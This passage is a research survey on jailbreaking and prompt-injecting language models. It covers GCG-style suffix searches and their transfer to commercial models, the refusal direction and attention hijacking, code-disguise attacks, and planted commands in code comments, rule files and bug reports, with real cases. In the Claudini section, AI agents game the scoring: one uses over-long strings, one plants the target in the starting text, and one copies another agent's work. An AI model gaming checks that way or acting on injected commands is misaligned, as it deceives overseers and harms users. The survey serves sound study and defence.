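Results from Eddoubi and colleagues show that a low success rate can understate a model's weaknesses. GCG strings made on DeepSeek's 7B chat model worked on that model at most 15% of the time, while strings made on Qwen2.5 worked on it up to 28% of the time. The DeepSeek model must have had weaknesses that the search on it missed. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about weaker searches in 2023.

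### Newer commercial models

Strings made on open models still transferred to commercial models released after the first GCG experiments, though the evidence here covers few of them. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes a version of GCG with an extra loss term meant to suppress refusals. On Llama-3, this raised the success rate from 2% to over 56%. The same strings succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o, without access to those models' token probabilities.

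The most recent test, in *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), includes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model that Google released in 2025. Strings made with ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 44.8% of HarmBench's 200 standard test requests, and strings from an improved search succeeded on 56.7%. Each rate averages three runs of one universal string, so the attacker didn't benefit from extra tries, unlike in 2023.

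This is high for strings made on a model from 2023, but it is hard to interpret because the main results don't include a rate for the plain requests, some of which Flash-Lite may answer without any attack. The same strings barely worked on Gemma-7B, an older open model from Google, where even the improved search reached only 7.2%. Flash-Lite is also the economy model in its family, so its vulnerability is weak evidence about the larger commercial models of 2025 and 2026.

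### Changing one part of the search

Most of the searches that followed GCG keep its loop and replace one part. The easiest part to change is the objective. Liu and colleagues noticed that the first token of the target is much harder to obtain than the rest, yet GCG weights all tokens equally. Their method, DeGCG, first searches for a string that makes only the first token likely, then continues with the full target. The full target restates the request, so a string can't succeed just by changing the subject. The first stage can run on a different model. Starting from a string found on Mistral raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 19.5% to 28.9%, with the same total number of steps.

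Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack changes both the objective and how swaps are chosen. Its loss first penalises refusals that follow the affirmative opening. Once the opening appears, the loss penalises the model's current useless answer, pushing the search towards a different one. This addresses the empty replies that made so many attacks fail in the AdvPrefix experiments.

The new rule for swaps is a response to GCG's preference for long jumps. For each possible token $v$, TAO-Attack first measures how well the jump from the current token $i$ lines up with the direction in which the loss falls:

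$$C_{v}=\frac{-\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_i)}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_i\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, and $\mathbf{e}_v$ and $\mathbf{e}_i$ are the two embeddings. The measure ignores length and equals 1 for a perfectly aligned jump. For example, a jump of length 3 at an angle of 60 degrees covers 1.5 units in the right direction, and a jump of length 1.2 at 20 degrees covers about 1.1. GCG would rank the first jump higher. TAO-Attack keeps the best-aligned tokens and then favours those that go further, so it may discard the first jump before comparing distances.

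Two groups questioned whether the string should go at the end. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put a short string into every gap in each of 50 requests and ran a brief search at each position. The end was never the best position. This is only weak evidence against the end, because in a request with a dozen gaps it would be best only about four times in 50 if every position were equally good. But it doesn't support always using the end either. Their full method spreads the tokens over several gaps, favouring those where the model's attention is highest. This helped a lot on Llama models but made no difference to GCG on Mistral or Qwen2.5, where GCG already succeeded 86% and 68% of the time.

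Eddoubi and colleagues moved the whole string to the front and searched for it there. This raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5 but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral. A test that tries only one position can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

BOSS, a method from Xiao and colleagues, replaces one run of 500 steps with ten short runs, then continues only the four most promising. It also puts extra emphasis on the training requests with the highest losses, because an average can hide them. If a string has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four requests, its average is 0.9, which is better than the 1.0 average of a string with a loss of 1.0 on each. But the first string may be useless on the fourth request, and lowering its other losses from 0.2 to 0.1 doesn't help the attacker.

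Other methods depart further from GCG. AmpleGCG, from 2024, trains a language model on successful GCG strings so that it can produce hundreds of new ones quickly. AutoDAN produces readable prompts by mixing and altering existing ones over many generations and keeping those that work best. Readable prompts are harder to detect with a filter that looks for gibberish. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, uses random search instead of gradients, changing tokens at random and keeping the changes that help. This search needs the probability of the target but not the model's weights, so an attacker can also use it on a closed model that reveals token probabilities.

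The table gives success rates on Llama-2-7B's chat version for the methods with comparable measurements.

| What the method changes | Tested by | GCG | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (DeGCG) | Liu and colleagues | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Objective and swaps (TAO-Attack) | Xu and colleagues | 54% | 100% |
| Position (SlotGCG) | Jeong and colleagues | 52% | 80% |
| Many short runs (BOSS) | Xiao and colleagues | 43.7% | 78.7% |
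| Trained generator (AmpleGCG) | Xu and colleagues | 54% | 28% |
| Readable prompts (AutoDAN) | Xu and colleagues | 54% | 26% |

The gains are comparable only within a row because the tests differ in difficulty. DeGCG and BOSS fit one string to many requests and are tested on new ones from HarmBench, which is harder than making a separate string for each AdvBench request. I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG, varies the opening, makes several swaps at once and starts from a string that worked on an easier request. It reached 100% on Llama-2 in Xu and colleagues' tests, the same as TAO-Attack, but only 29.8% in Xiao and colleagues' tests. AdvBench with one string per request has become too easy to distinguish the best methods.

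AmpleGCG and AutoDAN look weak on Llama-2 but did better on models with weaker defences. AutoDAN reached a 100% success rate on Vicuna and 96% on Mistral. Someone attacking a model like that might accept a lower maximum success rate in exchange for prompts that are quicker to make or harder to filter.

### Claudini: agents that write the search

People designed all these methods by reading earlier work, changing something and measuring the result. *Claudini* (2026) studies what happens when AI agents do this instead. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and scores of 33 earlier methods and a script that tested new ones with a fixed amount of computing. The agent's methods were programs that search for adversarial strings, rather than strings it wrote itself. It wrote a new method, ran it, looked at the loss and tried again, for around 100 versions.

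One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. Developers can put a model like this in front of a chatbot, so an attacker has to get past it first. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best earlier method got 47.5% of those requests through, while the agent's best methods got 75% and 80% through in two independent runs.

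The earlier methods did better on the development request. The best of them reached a loss of 0.02 on that request but averaged 0.91 on the new ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.23 for the agent's best method. The agent had found a way of searching that carried over to new requests, even though it had only one example to work with.

These results slightly overstate the agent's success, because the researchers picked the version from each run with the highest success rate on the same 40 requests, and some of the 100 versions were bound to do well by luck. But the earlier figure is also the best of 33, and luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 requests out of 40. The two runs also reached similar success rates with quite different methods.

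The other main experiment used a task with no harmful content. The agent had to find strings that made three older open models produce random sequences of tokens, so it couldn't rely on the meaning of the target. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the earlier methods with Optuna, a program that looks for better settings, running 100 trials for each. The agent's sixth version beat the best of those 2,500 trials. Its 82nd version reached a loss of 0.12, compared with Optuna's 1.41.

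The researchers then tried the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. They gave the model 50 harmless tasks along with untrusted text containing an adversarial string. An attack succeeded if the model abandoned the task and produced a harmless word of the attacker's choice. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best agent-written methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. The agent had developed them without using Meta-SecAlign or a prompt injection task.

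Only the search method transferred here. Each attack still needed the target model's gradients, unlike attacks that make a string on Vicuna and use it on GPT-4. The 100% also can't be compared with jailbreak rates, because forcing one harmless word is easier than getting a useful answer to a harmful request.

#### Mostly old parts in new combinations

The agents invented very little. In one of the safeguard runs, the agent combined TAO-Attack's way of ranking swaps by angle with a technique from a method called MAC that smooths the gradient over several steps, and all its later versions built on this combination. Most versions only changed settings, and the design that led to the 82nd version went through 46 such variants. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stalled search, such as replacing some tokens at random after a long stretch without progress.

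The agents did much better with the library of earlier methods. Opus 4.6 got the loss down to 0.12 with the library, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. So the agents were much better at building on existing methods than at replacing them. The researchers think their set-up may be partly responsible, because an agent could only test complete attacks and couldn't explore half-formed ideas as a person would. They regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

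The choice of agent also mattered. Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 independently arrived at the same basic idea, and their methods had average losses of 0.24 and 0.26 on new random targets. GPT-5.5's best legitimate method averaged 2.10, only slightly better than the best tuned earlier method at 2.45, and GLM-5.1's averaged 3.64.

#### Cheating and supervision

Some of the agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the search. Late in one safeguard run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed, trying many random starting points and starting each run from the previous best string. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target into the starting text, which made the random-token task almost trivial. In another run, it noticed that a Claude agent was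 using the same computers, looked up that agent's solutions and tried to build on them.

The researchers told GPT-5.5 not to use the shortcut, and stopped the other run and restarted it from a point before the copying. They also chose when to move to a new model during the random-token experiment. The loop could run for long stretches without people, but the results still depended on someone checking what the agents were doing.

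The researchers conclude that anyone proposing a defence should at least test it against attacks developed by agents in this way. That seems reasonable for defences of open models, since a developer who had tested Meta-SecAlign-70B only against a fixed set of older attacks would have measured 82% at most. The researchers also want new attacks to be compared with older ones tuned equally hard. Tuning alone cut the loss of the strongest earlier method from 4.02 to 2.45 on new random targets, so some of the gains that other papers report over GCG may come from better settings rather than better ideas.

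## What these inputs change inside the model

A GCG search needs only the loss, so it can find a working suffix without anyone knowing why the suffix works. To learn why, researchers record a model's internal calculations with and without the attack, then alter those calculations directly to see whether the reply changes. This requires the model's weights, so all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

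### Activations and attention

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds something to the list, and the values at a given layer are the token's activation there. If $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)}=\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}+\text{attention}_i^{(l)}+\text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

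The last term comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads. For every token, a head weights that token and the ones before it, then adds information from them in proportion to those weights. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the final activation of the last token in the prompt.

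A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request before it. It can only affect the tokens that follow, including the control tokens that open the assistant's turn. Because an attention head's weights always add up to 1, any attention that goes to the suffix leaves less for the request.

### The refusal direction

In the transfer experiments, the best predictor of a string's success was how far it pushed the model's state away from its refusal direction. That idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench, HarmBench and two other collections, and 128 harmless ones. For each layer, and for each control token after the user's message, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

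$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

This gave one candidate per layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that was best at stopping refusals when they removed it and causing refusals when they added it, while changing little else. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every activation that lies along it, in every layer and at every token:

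$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to a length of 1. To add the direction, they simply added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations in one layer.

Suppose the pancake-refusing chatbot's activations have only two numbers, which average (4, 5) after pancake questions and (1, 1) after other questions. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new pancake question with an activation of (5, 4) scores $0.6\times5+0.8\times4=6.2$ along this direction. Removing the direction changes the activation to (1.28, −0.96), which scores zero. A weather question with an activation of (1, 2) scores 2.2, but adding (3, 4) raises its score to 7.2, and the chatbot should then refuse to discuss the weather.

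Real models behaved much like this. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful material. When the direction was added, they refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

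Researchers can also make the removal permanent by editing the weights. On 159 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate was 79.2% for the edited Qwen 7B and 22.6% for the edited Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2 rate rose to 79.9% without the model's default system message, so that message could restore much of the model's resistance even with the direction removed.

The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. Scores on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

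Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and say it is unclear what it represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and the difference matters for understanding how jailbreaks work.

### What a suffix does to refusal

The same researchers then tested an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests that the model refused. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the plain requests. It dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix but stayed high with random suffixes, so extra gibberish alone doesn't explain the drop.

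The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, much of their attention moved to the suffix, and they contributed less to refusal.

A suffix can weaken refusal by drawing a head's attention away from the request, by adding something that opposes refusal, or both. In an invented example, a head gives the request a weight of 0.7, and the request's information adds 5 units of refusal per unit of weight, so the head contributes 3.5 units. If the suffix cuts the request's weight to 0.2, the contribution falls to 1.0. If the suffix itself also has a weight of 0.6 and adds −1 unit of refusal per unit of weight, the total falls to 0.4.

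Arditi and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only one suffix on one model.

### How suffixes hijack attention

Evidence from a wider range of GCG suffixes supports this account and shows that the effect occurs at the last control tokens before the reply. These tokens normally combine information from the whole prompt, and the model uses the result to start its reply. With a GCG suffix, an unusually large share of that information comes from the suffix, an effect known as attention hijacking.

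Hijacking also helps explain why some suffixes are universal. Suffixes that work on more requests tend to dominate the control tokens more strongly. If the suffix largely determines what those tokens contain, the particular request should matter less to whether the model refuses. The model can still answer the request, presumably because later tokens in the reply can attend to it directly, and the suffix hasn't changed its activations. Since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, interfering with the control tokens may be enough to prevent a refusal.

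Interventions in both directions suggest that hijacking helps the attack, which the correlation between domination and universality could not establish alone. Encouraging hijacking during the search makes GCG suffixes more universal, up to five times more in some cases, without extra computation. Suppressing it inside the model at least halves GCG's success rate, with very little loss of usefulness on ordinary requests. This mitigation requires access to the model's internal processing, which a developer has but a user who sees only the replies does not. Many attacks can still work after the success rate is halved, so either the suppression is incomplete or some suffixes also work in another way.

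*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects hijacking to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. The first token of a prompt, punctuation, control tokens and tokens in adversarial suffixes are often sinks. Strengthening the influence of the suffix's sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. These percentages are relative, so the largest changes would take a 20% success rate to about 75% or 3%.

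The sinks changed the model's activations along the refusal direction, and the changes built up from layer to layer until little refusal remained. So the suffix does more than distract the model from the request. The result held for several models and several kinds of suffix attack, whereas the original study covered one suffix on Qwen 1.8B.

### When refusal phrases disappear but no answer follows

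If suffixes work by weakening the refusal direction, a search that targets this direction might find better ones. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tested this on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They searched for suffixes that produced a low activation along the refusal direction, instead of the usual affirmative opening, and varied where in the model the activation had to be low. The results below are for harmful requests not used in the search.

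| Where the search reduced the refusal direction | Replies without a stock refusal phrase | Replies HarmBench's classifier judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain request) | 39% | 0% |
| One token in one layer | 84% | 4% |
| Every token in one layer | 81% | 1% |
| One token in every layer | 76% | 0% |
| Every token in every layer | 91% | 1% |
| Nowhere (ordinary GCG suffix) | 76% | 0% |
| Everywhere, by direct removal without a suffix | 98% | 62% |

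Targeting every token and layer removed the most refusal phrases. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread through the model rather than stored in one place, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that a broader target gives the search more information. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used the refusal direction from layer 14 in every layer, although that direction may differ in other layers.

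As the last column shows, the suffixes removed most of the refusal phrases but almost never produced a harmful answer, while removing the direction from the activations produced one 62% of the time. The model could evidently have answered many of the requests. Lowering the refusal direction just enough to change the wording of a reply therefore falls far short of a successful jailbreak. Counting refusal phrases is also a poor measure of whether a jailbreak worked, since 39% of the replies to plain requests contained no stock phrase and none of those replies were harmful.

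Weakening the direction with a suffix might still work, since each search in the test ran for only 200 steps. Ordinary GCG also produced no harmful answers in the test, although longer searches have succeeded on this model.

Cakar and colleagues also attacked several sizes of Gemma 3, using a faster search for an affirmative opening. The share of replies without a refusal phrase was 58% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 34% for the 4-billion model and zero for the 12-billion model. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more complicated way. But they did not measure a refusal direction in any of the Gemma models, so it may only have been harder to find successful attacks on the larger ones with the computing power available.

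### Where code-disguised requests end up

The best evidence on code disguises comes from the CodeMimicry experiments. Liang and colleagues collected 50 code prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 50 that the model had refused. For comparison, they had another model write 50 harmless unfinished programs. They recorded the activation of each prompt's last token in every layer.

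In the earlier layers, the refused prompts, the successful prompts and the harmless code overlapped. From layer 16 onwards, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones stayed mixed with the harmless code.

Liang and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for code by subtracting the average activation for harmless programs from the average for refused prompts. Refused prompts scored higher than harmless ones along this direction because it was defined by the difference between those two groups. The successful jailbreak prompts were not used in the calculation, so their scores are more informative. These scores stayed close to those of harmless code in every layer.

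The code prompts' closeness to harmless prompts doesn't by itself show that the disguise avoided triggering refusal. The researchers sorted the attack prompts by whether the model refused, and earlier work found that the state of the last token almost perfectly predicts refusal, so prompts that got an answer were likely to resemble other answered prompts anyway. The adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B also moved harmful requests close to harmless ones, probably by suppressing refusal. The code prompts never moved towards refusal in one layer and back in a later one, which is slightly better evidence that the disguise avoided triggering it.

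A steering test by Liang and colleagues adds causal evidence. They calculated the difference between the average activations of refused and successful prompts, then shifted activations along it while the model was running. (Their text and formula give opposite directions for this difference, but the results fit the formula.) Shifting successful prompts towards the refused group made the model refuse more of them. Larger shifts produced more refusals, and shifts near layer 16 produced the most. Shifting refused prompts the other way made the model complete harmful code.

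So the difference between the two groups affects whether the model refuses, and isn't just correlated with refusal. The second half of the test shows that the model had understood at least some of the prompts it refused, since it could complete them after the shift. But the test can't show how the successful prompts ended up near harmless code. Adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so a refusal after steering is weak evidence of what the prompt would have triggered by itself.

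The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, tested with 50 successful prompts, 27 refused prompts and the same 50 harmless programs. Steering worked best near layer 40, about halfway through the model. Layer 16 is at a similar relative depth in the smaller model. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to small models, although both models come from the same family.

### Suppressing a refusal and avoiding one

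In both kinds of attack, the activation just before the reply looks like the activation after a harmless prompt, but the attacks seem to produce this similarity in different ways. A suffix leaves the request in plain English, which would normally trigger a refusal, but interferes with the tokens that carry the refusal forward. A code disguise changes the request itself, so the features that would trigger a refusal may never become strong.

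The evidence for suppression is stronger than the evidence for avoidance because the same request produces a high refusal activation without the adversarial suffix and a low one with it. For avoidance, Liang and colleagues compared successful code prompts with refused code prompts and harmless code, but didn't report where the same requests would fall in plain English.

Another of their experiments suggests that avoidance isn't the whole explanation. CodeMimicry surrounds its unfinished program with instructions, including a ban on words commonly used in refusals. With the full instructions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o. Without the ban, it succeeded 32% of the time, about the same as the program with no instructions (36%). On that model, much of the success came from an instruction that works against refusal, which is an example of competing objectives. The code may keep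 the refusal weak, and the instruction may then overcome what is left of it.

If a machine-generated suffix only suppresses refusal, the model should still represent the request as harmful, but a successful code disguise should weaken both the refusal and that representation of harm.

Several findings suggest that a model's representation of harm can persist during a jailbreak. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the user's instruction and the second at the control tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report features for harm that persist under attack, with evidence from specialised attention heads. Arditi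 and colleagues measured a large drop in refusal, but they cite earlier work in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) instead found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's activations. It also extracted a direction from one class of jailbreak that could reduce the success of other, dissimilar classes. If such different attacks share a mechanism, the two routes, suppression and avoidance, may be less distinct than they seem.

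Part of the disagreement could come from where researchers measure. A suffix can't affect the tokens before it, so any sign of harm at the request's own tokens must survive. That sign could still be weak at the end of the prompt, where the suffix dominates. A code disguise can weaken it everywhere, because it replaces the request's tokens. A good test would give one model three versions of each request (plain English, with a suffix, and as code) and measure harmfulness and refusal at the same positions in each. Until someone does this, the contrast between the two families is a reasonable inference from separate experiments on different models.

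What these inputs change inside commercial chatbots is even less certain. Outsiders can't record those models' activations, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to proprietary models or to models larger than those they tested.

### More than one refusal direction

Papers also differ in how they calculate "the refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, and Liang and colleagues compared refused code prompts with harmless code. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, also used a difference of averages, but between prompts the models refused and prompts they didn't. These calculations may produce different directions, even in the same model.

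There is also direct evidence that several directions can each control refusal. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of these directions, which form a shape called a cone. A simple cone built from two directions also contains every mixture of the two with positive weights. This is compatible with the original experiments, which showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, not that it was the only one.

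*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but it also refused needlessly more often. The researchers attribute this to a core of features shared across refusals, with additional features for each category that mainly affect how the model words its refusal. The shared core explains why a single direction works so well as a control. But when the researchers removed individual directions, other components of refusal remained.

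An attack may also depend on changes that the refusal direction doesn't capture. In the transfer study, Ball and colleagues found that a string's success on other requests and models also correlated with how far it moved the activations at right angles to the refusal direction. Two strings that weaken that direction equally could therefore differ in how well they transfer.

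## Commands planted in code and documents that the model reads

In a prompt injection, unlike in the jailbreaks described so far, the user is the victim. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to tidy the code of a recipe website, and a stranger has left a comment in one of the files with an instruction to replace every pancake recipe with a waffle recipe. If the assistant obeys, the stranger has controlled it without using the chat.

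Refusal training doesn't help much here, because the planted command usually calls for a routine action, such as editing a file or opening a web address. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imprompter* that these attacks don't violate a content policy. Loading an image, for example, can be fine or harmful depending on the task. The source of the instruction matters, but the model has no reliable way to identify it.

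### One stream of tokens

*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents (assistants that can edit files and run commands), writes the first input to the model as

$$I_0=P_{\text{sys}}\oplus P_{\text{sr}}\oplus P_{\text{user}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sys}}$ is the system message, $P_{\text{sr}}$ holds the rules and reusable instructions set up for the project, $P_{\text{user}}$ is the user's request, and $\oplus$ joins the texts end to end. When the agent opens a file, software adds the contents to the same sequence. Control tokens may mark where each part begins, but they are only more tokens in the sequence, and a sentence in a file can still affect the reply as much as a sentence from the user.

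Code comments are a good place to hide a command because they don't affect the program, so adding one won't make a test fail. People skim comments, but an assistant has good reason to read them because they explain what the code is for. Commands can also be hidden in text that people can't see. GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code, doesn't display HTML comments (notes between special markers) in bug reports, but most agents receive the raw text with the comments included. Unicode characters with no visible shape can also spell out a whole message.

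Hidden text for AI agents on GitHub is nearly always in HTML comments, a simpler method than invisible characters. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) checked the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular projects. They found hidden text for agents in 107 projects, most of it harmless, and 105 of these used HTML comments. Invisible characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, almost always for legitimate reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling, and only one of these files used them to instruct an AI agent. One attacker also wrote the hidden instruction in hexadecimal, a code of digits and letters. Base64 jailbreaks use the same trick to avoid a refusal, but here its purpose is to get past filters.

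Attackers can also plant commands in rule files, which contain standing instructions for coding assistants. They don't need to hide these files, because developers share them and import them into their own projects. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested terminal commands planted in rule files, with success rates of up to 84%, according to Nakibly and Babo. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes a related flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. Up to version 1.7, Cursor loaded a project's rule files automatically, and if the user's settings were permissive, a planted rule could lead to commands running on the user's computer.

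### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

The first case involves GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. According to *CVE-2025-53773*, an entry on the flaw by the security company Wiz, an attacker could plant a prompt in a source file that made Copilot change a settings file, because Copilot could change project files without asking. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes what appears to be the same flaw under a different catalogue number, and explains that Copilot could edit the settings file to approve its own terminal commands. The attacker's commands could then run on the developer's computer.

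The official record, CVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10. It lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected until 17.14.12 and links to Microsoft's patch. In an assessment added a day after the record appeared in August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency listed no known exploitation.

The second case comes from Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, whose developers use an AI agent to spot duplicate bug reports. In July 2026, someone filed a plausible crash report with a hidden comment disguised as a maintenance notice. The comment contained an instruction to copy the agent's access key to a place where a later step might reveal it. Depending on its permissions, a stolen key can let someone change the project's code. Nakibly and Babo, who found the comment, don't report that the agent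 followed the instruction.

In the third case, also from July 2026, a bug report on Microsoft's Agent Framework contained a hidden note to the AI that screens incoming reports to keep out untrusted material. The note falsely claimed that the report had already passed review and demanded a verdict that would have let it through if the AI had complied.

In these last two cases, the hidden text was still in place on 10 November 2026, where any agent could read it. The text of a bug report remains after the report is closed.

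Such attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, and found 43 attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make an agent do an extra task for the attacker, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. The search covered only hidden text, so the total is a lower bound. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Twenty-four attacks addressed a specific agent that the targeted project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the set-up.

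### Searching for an action

People wrote the attacks above in ordinary language, but a computer can also search for a string that triggers an action. In 2024, Fu and colleagues adapted GCG to find strings that make a model write a tool call, the exact text that makes the surrounding software do something, such as fetch an image from a web address. In their main experiment, the address had to contain personal information from the user's conversation, so loading the image would send that information to the attacker.

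This is harder than obtaining an affirmative opening, because a tool call with one wrong character may do nothing. The right text also changes with every conversation. Fu and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over many conversations and gave extra weight to the fixed beginning of the call:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the whole call, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}$ is the loss for its fixed beginning, and $\lambda$ sets the extra weight on that beginning. Suppose one candidate string gives the beginning a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.12, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The second has the lower ordinary loss, 2.12 compared with 2.23. With $\lambda=1$, however, the first has the lower joint loss, 2.33 compared with 3.32, so the search keeps the first string, which is much more likely to start a valid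 call.

Starting from a row of exclamation marks made the search almost impossible, so the researchers started from a plain English instruction broken up with punctuation. They often didn't allow English words as replacements, which pushed the search towards strings that a person couldn't read.

The researchers made the strings on open models and tested them on two commercial chatbots, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM, using 25 conversations that contained personal information. The table compares the better string for each chatbot with a plain English instruction. The last two columns count only the conversations with a valid tool call.

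| Chatbot and text | Valid tool call | Share of sent terms that were personal information | Share of personal information sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, searched string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, searched string | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The searched strings were less precise than plain English, but they triggered the tool much more often. Across all conversations, the LeChat string sent about 41% of the personal information, compared with about 21% for plain English. The paper's summary gives a success rate of nearly 80% for LeChat, which is closer to the precision on the open model (79.8%) than to the paper's result for LeChat itself (70.4%).

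Searching for a string didn't always help much. In a separate test of extracting keywords, a plain instruction produced a valid call 86% of the time on the open Mistral model, compared with 90% for the best string. The string's main advantage there was that a person couldn't tell what it was for. Fu and colleagues put the string directly into the chat in their tests, as if the user had copied it from a prompt-sharing website. They also suggest planting strings in web pages and emails, but their results don't show how well that would work.

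Mistral fixed the leak within four days of the report by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. The model could still produce the tool call, but the call no longer did anything.

Later attacks have also tried to make models take actions, often using readable text. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an attack meant to make an agent produce a fixed output, the name of the attacker's tool. In one version, which needs no gradients, a language model repeatedly rewrites part of the tool's description and counts how many questions lead the agent to pick that tool. *ContextLeak* (2026) has a model write tool names and descriptions meant to get the agent to choose the tool and pass it private information.

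### Separating instructions from data

A developer can train a model to rank its sources, so that the system message outranks the user and the user outranks anything in a file. The training examples include commands in low-ranking text, and the correct reply ignores them. For the recipe website, the model would tidy the code and ignore the planted command about pancakes. This training can still fail against a search that uses the model's gradients, as the attacks on Meta-SecAlign in *Claudini* showed.

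Marking changes the input instead. Software wraps untrusted text in delimiters, and the developer tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. Nakibly and Babo did this for the models that sorted their GitHub findings, since those models also had to read the attacks. They also deleted any imitation delimiters from the text so that an attacker couldn't fake the end of the marked passage. But delimiters are tokens too, so they help only if the model has learned to treat marked text as data.

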